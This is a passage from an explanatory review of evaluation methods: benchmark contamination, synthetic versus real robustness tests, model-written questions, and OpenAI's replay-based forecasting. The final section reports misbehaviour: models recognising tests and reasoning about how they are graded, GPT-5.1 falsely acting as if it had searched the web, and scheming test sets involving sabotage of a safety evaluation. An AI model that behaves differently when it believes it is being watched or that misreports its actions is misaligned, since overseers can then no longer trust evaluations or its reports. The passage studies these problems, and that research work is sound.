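| Size | 1,205 problems | 100 templates with 50 versions each |
| Possible reasons for a lower score | Familiarity with GSM8K, or harder new problems | Reliance on the original names and numbers, or harder arithmetic |

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new test set, GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. Other people could barely tell the two sets apart. They picked the GSM1k problem out of a group of five 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so the GSM1k problems don't seem harder.

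Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so a consistent pattern across a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models assigning a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was weak and had exceptions. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training but showed hardly any drop. Math-Shepherd had a large drop although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic feedback on steps of reasoning, which may have passed on GSM8K's solutions without its questions. GSM1k therefore measures the whole advantage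 of familiarity with the old test, including any gained by choosing models by their GSM8K scores, but it can't show how much of that advantage comes from copied questions.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used them to generate new versions. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, and changing the numbers usually lowered scores more. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original versions was towards the high end of the scores on the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would score lower on the new versions even without contamination.

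Mirzadeh and colleagues also made 50 sets of 100 questions and found gaps of 12 to 15 points between some models' best and worst sets, which they took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance can produce such variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The variation does show that the model sometimes solves one version of a problem and fails another, but that is already likely at 80% accuracy.

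Larger numbers could also make the arithmetic harder, but Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they kept the numbers close to the original ranges and that the models' arithmetic remained accurate within the expanded ones. The templates also cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues point out in tests of this kind. A model that has memorised a solution method can therefore reuse it for every version.

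The biggest drops, of up to 65%, came from a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, someone picks kiwis, five of which are "a bit smaller than average", and some models subtracted those five. This variant tests sensitivity to distraction, and a model could fail it without having seen GSM8K.

Both replacements soon became easy for the strongest models. GPT-4o had a negligible drop on GSM-Symbolic, and by June 2024 the top models had reported scores over 95% on GSM8K. Newer models need to be tested on harder questions, and the drops measured in 2024 are weak evidence about them.

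### Relatives on both sides of the split

Removing exact copies doesn't remove pictures of the same patient, street or object. Suppose 60% of the city's test pictures come from crossings that also appear in the training data. If the model gets 2% of those wrong and 10% of the others, its overall error rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. That may be a good estimate for the current mix of crossings, but the error rate at a new crossing would be 10%.

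A visual style shared by the training and test data is harder to notice. Sketches and paintings tested ImageNet models on unfamiliar styles, because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. CLIP's web training data contains many drawings, so these styles are familiar to it. The data also contains the common corruptions used in older robustness tests.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed pictures from the web collection LAION until the rest were no more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but still did well overall. Close matches to test pictures in the training data therefore can't fully explain CLIP's results.

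This still left many drawings that didn't closely resemble any one test picture. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated LAION's natural photographs from its drawings and other renditions, trained models on each group, and found that training examples in the same style as the test accounted for a significant part of CLIP's performance. A good score on sketches is still evidence that a model can recognise sketches, but it is weak evidence that the model would cope with a style it has never seen.

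### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how exposure and faulty scoring can together spoil a test. It consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check the change. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed the problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for additional features. The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because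 OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to solve. But the faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. Each model could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

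The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while a model that writes a good alternative fails. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a later release of the software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", even though it uses real problems and real code.

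### Protecting a test, and the cost

The simplest protection is to keep the test private. The city could give its pictures to a university, which would run the supplier's model and return only a total score. This stops the supplier from studying individual mistakes, but the university needs a secure way to run the model and must have no financial stake in the result. With commercial language models, whoever holds the test often has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, so they held back some extra problems in case the others leaked.

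Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. OpenAI could show readers the faulty SWE-bench tests because the benchmark is public. If the city's pictures had wrong labels or left out the poorer districts, only the university could notice. Zhang and colleagues eased this problem by publishing 50 sample questions and promising to release the full set by June 2025. A custodian could also let an independent auditor inspect the test in confidence.

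Limiting submissions slows adaptation to the test but also delays feedback, so developers need a separate validation set for everyday decisions. The limit should apply to the whole company, since it could otherwise use several accounts. For tests that are already public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive text that helps developers find test files and remove them from training data. These measures work only if developers filter their training data.

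Testing on data created after the model's training ended rules out direct copying, if the developer reports that date honestly and doesn't update the model. But the inputs themselves may also change over time. Recht and colleagues avoided recent photographs for ImageNetV2 because cars and mobile phones no longer looked the same. A lower score on new data could therefore reflect either contamination of the old test or a real change in the inputs. New data can also be closely related to the training data, as when new pictures show a crossing that the model was trained on.

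Writing fresh questions takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems and ended up with 1,205. Even a careful replacement can turn out harder than the original, as ImageNetV2 did. It's better to collect more data than the first test needs and withhold a random part of it for later. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet.

The city could do this by setting aside a random half of its crossings and not using them for several years. If the model later did much better on the other half, a difference in how people collected the pictures could not explain the gap. However, each test would have fewer crossings, so both estimates would be less precise.

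## Do scores on synthetic tests predict scores on real data?

Real test data is expensive to collect and loses its value as developers use it. The supplier of the roadside cameras might therefore prefer to rely on a synthetic test, which it can rerun as often as it likes. Whether that works depends on what the supplier wants to predict. Suppose it tests three models, then trains model B on digital fog and tests it again, with these invented results:

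| Model | Error on digital fog | Error on real fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 14% |
| B | 10% | 17% |
| C | 20% | 22% |
| B after training on digital fog | 4% | 17% |

The synthetic test correctly predicts how the original three models rank on real fog. It doesn't predict their scores, since A makes almost three times as many errors on real fog as on digital fog. It also doesn't predict the effect of the repair, which more than halved B's error on digital fog but made no difference on real fog. Evidence that a synthetic test can predict one of these is therefore not evidence that it can predict the other two.

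### Taking ordinary accuracy into account

Better models tend to do better on everything, so synthetic and real scores can rise together even if the synthetic test measures nothing specific to robustness. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary data to 75% on shifted data, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points while the first lost only 5.

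To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary data and acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a model with that ordinary accuracy. They estimate β from 78 standard models, which developers trained on ImageNet without trying to make them especially robust. They fit a straight line to the log odds of the accuracies, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%.

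For a rough calculation, we can use the simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, their rebuilt ImageNet test: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. It predicts 68.6% for the 80% model and 79.7% for the 90% model. Their effective robustness would be 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

A model's expected drop in accuracy depends on its ordinary accuracy, so comparing drops isn't enough to judge robustness. On the same line, a model with 60% ordinary accuracy should lose 13.6 points and one with 80% should lose 11.4, although neither is unusually robust.

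Effective robustness can also be misleading by itself. Suppose a training method lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 68.6% to 55%. The line predicts 46.4% shifted accuracy for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness has risen from zero to 8.6 points even though the model makes more mistakes on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes (−13.6 points here). A useful method should improve both measures.

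### The 2020 comparison

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. For the models with non-standard training, they compared effective robustness on synthetic tests and on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to cause errors. The corruption score therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

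However, there was very little variation to predict, because ordinary accuracy alone predicts the standard models' ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the notable exceptions were trained on far more data than standard ImageNet contains, and their reported effective robustness was at most 2.1 points. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 pictures, so chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of nearly half a point. The correlation could therefore be low even if corruption scores measured something useful. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other real test sets, and ordinary accuracy was a less precise predictor on some of those.

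Adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked pictures, were an exception on video. Each model classified a video frame and its close neighbours, and was scored on its worst prediction. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. This makes sense because neighbouring frames, like attacked pictures and their originals, differ only slightly. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks usually did worse on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50, with average accuracy 8.5 points lower on the first collection and 0.7 points lower on the second.

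These results are mostly of historical interest because the models are obsolete. They are also based on scores averaged over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted certain real shifts much better than the average did, but none did so consistently.

### Real blur, drawings and shopfronts

In the same year, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. One of their new real test sets, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions of 200 kinds of ImageNet object, including paintings, toys and embroideries. They also introduced DeepAugment, an augmentation that makes distorted but recognisable copies of training pictures. It passes each picture through an image-processing network while randomly disturbing the network's internal calculations.

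The table shows how different training affected ResNet-50's errors on photographs and renditions of the same kinds of object.

| Training | Error on renditions | Error on photographs | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 7.9% | 56.0 |
| With about 10 times more labelled pictures | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.8 |
| Adversarial training | 68.6% | 25.1% | 43.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 8.1% | 54.0 |
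| AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 percentage points and hardly changed the error on photographs. Both methods also improve results on ImageNet-C, a test built from 15 types of artificial corruption, so in this case methods that helped on synthetic data also helped on real pictures. Adversarial training had the smallest gap between the errors on photographs and renditions but the highest error on renditions, which again shows that the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness.

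Taori and colleagues confirmed the result with their own measure, finding that the combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The two groups therefore agree that augmentation can help with renditions, but they disagree about how well this result generalizes to other real data.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs by searching Flickr for the names of objects together with the word "blurry". A follow-up, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures. It summarises the evidence for four approaches:

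| Approach | ImageNet-C | Real blur | Renditions | Clothing | Shopfronts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models | Helped | Helped | Helped | Didn't help | Not tested |
| Self-attention (links between distant parts of the picture) | Helped | Helped | Didn't help | Didn't help | Not tested |
| Varied augmentation | Helped | Helped | Helped | Didn't help | Didn't help |
| Training on more data first | Helped | Helped | Didn't help | Didn't help | Not tested |

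The clothing pictures differ in garment size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. The shopfront networks were trained on pictures taken in North America in 2019. Their error rate roughly doubled on French shopfronts, whichever augmentation the researchers used.

ImageNet-C predicted best when the real change was close to one of its own corruptions. It includes several kinds of blur, so real blur was fairly easy to predict. Renditions mainly change texture and fine detail, as many corruptions do, and there ImageNet-C gave the correct prediction for only two of the four approaches. Noise and blur do not resemble the change to French shopfronts. The result for blur also rests on error rates that were not adjusted for ordinary accuracy, so larger models may have done better on blurry pictures because they do better on most pictures.

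### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If ImageNet-C predicts poorly because its corruptions are too similar, a more varied selection might do better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this with 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They measured how much training on one corruption helped with another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six categories. Most of the categories are easy to interpret, such as blurs, lighting changes or colour distortions.

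They then assembled thousands of synthetic tests at random from these categories. For 21 models, they compared the accuracy loss on each synthetic test with the loss on five real test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a collection of sketches. The table gives the average correlations.

| Synthetic test | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with real tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
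| 3 from each of 2 categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 6 categories | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Covering more categories improved the prediction when the number of corruptions was fixed at six. Adding corruptions while keeping the categories balanced also helped. When Laugros and colleagues unbalanced the categories in tests with 12 corruptions each, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680. A small, varied test can therefore predict slightly better than a larger one that is mostly noise and blur.

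The improvement over ImageNet-C is small and doesn't hold on every dataset. The balanced tests predicted losses on renditions better (a correlation of 0.707 against 0.565) but losses on ImageNetV2 worse (0.785 against 0.857), and Laugros and colleagues don't know why. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison between tests is somewhat more precise because every test uses the same models.

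The correlation of 0.857 that Laugros and colleagues found between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is much higher than the 0.24 in the study by Taori and colleagues. The two studies used different models, but the way they measured robustness probably explains much of the difference. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models. They say that this is safe when the models have similar ordinary accuracy, and that theirs do. But their set includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and in the rendition experiment adversarial training tripled the error rate on ordinary photographs. Part of the 0.857 correlation therefore likely reflects general accuracy.

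More recent work on street scenes is closer to the city's problem. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. The models' average performance on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with their average performance on pictures taken in real bad weather. This supports using synthetic weather to choose between such models. It doesn't show that error rates are the same on synthetic and real pictures, and the correlation could again come partly from some models being better in all conditions.

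### Models trained on web data

Effective robustness is harder to interpret for models trained on web data. The baseline β comes from models trained only on ImageNet, which contains mostly photographs. Taori and colleagues found effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R for models trained on extra data. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram, the source of some of this data, contains renditions. Part of the gain may therefore come from having seen similar styles in training, as with CLIP and drawings.

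Web-trained models can also look equally robust on one test and very different on another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The models handled changes of style about equally well. Under mild corruption their failure rates differed by at most 5%, but at the highest severity the rates ranged from 29.6% to 51.6%. A test of artistic styles or a synthetic test at one low severity would have shown little of this difference.

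Severity can change how models rank. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters pictures gradually, found that model rankings shifted as the change became stronger. It found the same across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. If the city's fog is usually light, a ranking averaged over all severities could favour the wrong model.

A model's ranking on a synthetic test may also depend on a minor technical choice. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared versions of one vision transformer with different prior training. The CLIP versions tended to rank worse under Gaussian noise. The paper traced this mainly to the constants used to rescale input pixel values, and replacing them made the CLIP versions more robust. Someone who saw only the ranking might have blamed CLIP's training on web data. The weakness could still matter in practice, since pictures taken in poor light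 are often noisy.

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), large pretrained models did well on datasets where researchers had built in a known shift, but were often less effective on real-world datasets, including the camera-trap photographs and tumour slides from *WILDS*. So success on a controlled shift still doesn't guarantee success on a real one. None of these studies repeats the 2020 correlation analysis on a large set of current models, so we don't know whether web training has made corruption scores better or worse at predicting effective robustness.

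### Test questions written by language models

For language models, the equivalent question is whether a test written by a model ranks systems in the same order as one written by people. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer.

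They had GPT-4o write 100 questions and answers for each of four document collections, and compared the results with those from 94 to 100 human-written questions per collection. For each scoring method they calculated Kendall's τ between the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

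One experiment compared four retriever settings with the same language model. The rankings from the synthetic and real tests mostly agreed. Scoring answers with BLEU, which measures the wording they share with a reference answer, gave an average τ of 0.84 over the four collections. Scoring them by similarity of meaning gave an average of 0.67. The other experiment compared up to five language models with the same retriever. There the rankings often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative.

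These rankings are very small. Four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. A random ordering would reach at least 0.67 one time in six. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't test for statistical significance because they had so few systems. The retriever ranking was also fairly easy to predict, since systems that retrieved more passages usually did better.

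They suggest two reasons for the disagreement about language models. GPT-4o may have written questions and answers in a style that favours its own answers. The synthetic questions were also usually more specific than the human ones. For example, a person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, which depends on the year, while GPT-4o asked which award a named actor won at a named film festival. Models differ in how they handle vague questions, but this would matter less in the retriever experiment, where all the systems used the same model.

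The synthetic test even failed to rank retriever settings as the human questions did when the measure was whether the most relevant passages came first (average τ of only 0.08). GPT-4o had written each synthetic question from a document in the collection, and the top passage was usually enough to answer it. The top passage wasn't enough for many human questions, so the synthetic test made retrieval look easier than it was.

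### Inflated scores and similar rankings

One search dataset allows a more direct comparison because it includes both real and synthetic queries, and both people and GPT-4 judged how relevant the results were. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used it to analyse search systems on 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones. Systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries, and higher still when GPT-4 was the judge.

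The ranking of systems was less affected, with moderate to high rank correlations between the synthetic and human tests. But GPT-4's judgments showed some bias towards GPT-based systems, raising their scores by 0.032 more than those of traditional systems on mean average precision, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1. On another measure, the difference was 0.018 and not statistically significant. The synthetic test is therefore a poor guide to a search system's absolute performance, but a somewhat better guide to which system is best.

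In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found that model rankings from synthetic and human-written questions agreed closely in some conditions. They had language models write questions from passages in 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, then tested 13 models on both sets. For multiple-choice questions written by a group of models, Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets was 0.91, but the ordinary correlation between accuracies was only 0.74.

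The rank correlation uses each model's average over all the datasets, while the accuracy correlation treats each model's score on each dataset as a separate point. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a user with only one small collection of documents will probably see weaker agreement than 0.91. The tested models also ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, and models that differ this much are much easier to rank than several leading models.

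The results depended heavily on which model wrote the questions and on the format:

| Question writer | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Group of five models | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
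| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that every model scored close to 100%. The questions were unusually long, and Majurski and Matuszek think the extra detail helped models find the answer. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily write a better test.

Llama-4-Maverick had lightly rewritten most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong answers for the multiple-choice format. This could have made the human-written and synthetic tests more alike. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewriting and report minimal differences.

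They also used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test that people had assembled. Between the two tests, models' rankings had a correlation of 0.83 and their accuracies 0.78, although the new questions didn't cover the same topics. They checked 120 of the new questions by hand and found 111 completely correct. About 7.5% of the questions therefore had errors, so such a test can't reliably separate models that get more than about 92% right, and they say the method isn't yet suitable for the strongest models.

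### When "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Real failures can be too rare to test, a common problem. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test from 491 real queries in company logs and wanted to see how models handle documents that contradict each other. They found only 27 natural conflicts, so they had a language model create 282 more by changing facts such as dates, names and numbers in correct documents.

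To check that the synthetic conflicts were realistic, they compared the average results of 13 models on the two kinds:

| Measure | Natural conflicts | Synthetic conflicts | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model recognises the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% | 0.120 |
| Model follows every instruction | 16.0% | 15.6% | 0.826 |
| Share of the answer's claims that the documents support | 82.7% | 68.4% | below 0.001 |

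Miao and colleagues conclude that the synthetic conflicts match the difficulty of natural ones on the two measures they consider most important. But a p-value of 0.120 means only that the test didn't detect a difference. For a single model that recognises 36% of natural conflicts and 32.2% of synthetic ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64/27 + 0.322 × 0.678/282) ≈ 9.6 points,

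so the 95% margin of error is about 19 points. The true difference could easily be large. Testing 13 models doesn't solve this, because they all faced the same 27 natural conflicts. If those happened to be unusually easy, they would probably be easy for most of the models.

An equivalence test is the right tool for this purpose. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Miao and colleagues ran one, but with a limit of 20 percentage points. If models recognised 36% of natural conflicts, that limit would allow anything between 16% and 56% on synthetic ones. The best and worst of the 13 models are only 26 points apart on this measure, so two sets of conflicts could pass the test even if scores on them differed by almost as much as the scores of those two models.

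Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of natural conflicts is small. They would need about 126 to bring the margin of error for one model down to 10 points. The significant difference in supported claims suggests that the synthetic conflicts affect answers in a way the natural ones don't.

### Why a test can succeed at one prediction and fail at another

A synthetic score can be wrong by the same amount for every system or by different amounts. Write rᵢ for the real score of system i and bᵢ for the error in its synthetic score, so that

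synthetic score = rᵢ + bᵢ.

If every system has the same b, the synthetic test gives the wrong scores but the right ranking. Suppose instead that system i is really better than system j. The synthetic test ranks them correctly only if

rᵢ − rⱼ > bⱼ − bᵢ.

The ranking is therefore more reliable when the systems differ a lot in quality and the test's errors are similar for each. In the search study, if a traditional system were really 0.02 better than a GPT-based one in mean average precision, GPT-4's extra 0.032 for the GPT-based system would wrongly put that system ahead by 0.012. If the traditional system were 0.10 better, the ranking would still be correct.

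A test can also predict the average score of a group of systems well but rank the systems incorrectly. If b is positive for half of them and negative for the other half, the errors cancel out in the average. The comparison of natural and synthetic conflicts averaged scores over models, so even a convincing result wouldn't have shown that both kinds of conflict rank the models in the same order.

Predicting the effect of a repair is different, because the repair can change b. When the supplier trains model B on digital fog, the synthetic score may rise because the model has learned to recognise the fog filter, while the real score stays the same. A strong correlation between synthetic and real scores across existing models doesn't rule this out. Those models may do well on both tests because they are better in general, and training on the filter doesn't produce that kind of improvement.

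Scores on a synthetic test can help predict results on real data even when training to improve those scores does little to make models more robust. Taori and colleagues found that scores on brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of results on real test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. But models trained with brightness changes or blur didn't have substantial effective robustness on those test sets.

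Some fixes that work on synthetic tests also work on real data, as augmentation did for renditions. In *CNS-Bench*, training ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of synthetic and ImageNet images improved its results on a real shifted dataset without making it significantly worse on ordinary ImageNet. But we can't tell from a synthetic score alone whether a fix will carry over.

The supplier can check whether the repair works on real fog by testing model B on the same real foggy pictures before and after the repair. If the repair changes whether B is right on 100 of 1,000 independent pictures, the margin of error for the change in its error rate is about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a repair that cuts the error rate on real fog by 6 points from one that works only on digital fog.

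## Do replayed real conversations forecast an assistant's behaviour better than written scenarios?

Before releasing a new version of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, the developer wants to know how it will behave with real users, for example how often it will claim to have searched the web when it hasn't. The developer could write scenarios designed to elicit this false claim. Or it could take recorded conversations with the current version, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new version write the next reply.

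### Why written scenarios can mislead

OpenAI published a version of this replay method in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give three reasons why the usual tests don't predict behaviour in use well.

One weakness of written scenarios is narrow coverage, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing a scenario for it. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Few testers would have thought to look for this behaviour, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

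Written test prompts are also unrepresentative, because testers choose ones that are likely to cause trouble. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, or one in a million.

The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Say a model misbehaves at rate u when it takes a situation to be real and at rate t when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

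measured rate = (1 − a)u + at.

With u = 2%, t = 0.5% and a = 90%, the test gives 0.65%, about a third of the rate in use. If t and u were equal, recognition wouldn't affect the result. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong.

Taking prompts from real users doesn't solve all of this. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) checked whether tests of language models covered eight features of interaction with users, such as handling unclear requests. Chatbot Arena, which collects users' own prompts and votes, at least partially covered four. Arena-Hard, which consists of filtered Chatbot Arena prompts, covered only one.

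### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed each finished conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how somebody might oversee or grade the model.

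| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Written tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Written tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
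| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

When asked, the model recognised almost every written test, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms on real traffic were conversations in which users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The model seldom reasoned about oversight while solving the AIME problems, even though they look nothing like ordinary conversation.

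The 26.80% for scheming tests is also an average over 15 very different sets. One set, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation, contained about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 43.68%. In eight of the others, the monitor found no mention of a test. Awareness therefore needs to be measured separately for each test.

Replayed traffic was close to real traffic on all three measures. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model would have to continue another model's conversations, and the experiment didn't test whether it would detect that the earlier replies were not its own.

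### Deployment Simulation step by step

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
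4. Have another model grade every reply for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given kind is the forecast. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After release, grade a sample of real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

The method forecasts r(X), the rate of some misbehaviour once model X is in use, from r(X → Y), the rate when X continues conversations that users had with model Y. X writes only one reply per conversation, so the method doesn't capture how users would respond to X or what X would then do. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

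The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and identifying details were removed automatically. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the results cover a large part of ChatGPT's use but not all of it.

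GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some involve forbidden content, such as harassment or praise for extremism. Others are dishonest, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. These failures are rare, so the study counts them per 100,000 replies.

### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, and which cover only nine kinds of forbidden content. Because these prompts are also real, the study shows how a random sample of real conversations compares with a deliberately difficult one, and doesn't directly compare real conversations with invented scenarios.

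The analysis of the direction of change covered the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases. A change counted as large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Forecast of whether the rate would rise or fall | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large changes, all three releases | 12 of 13 right | 7 of 13 right |
| Large changes, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
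| All changes, all three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

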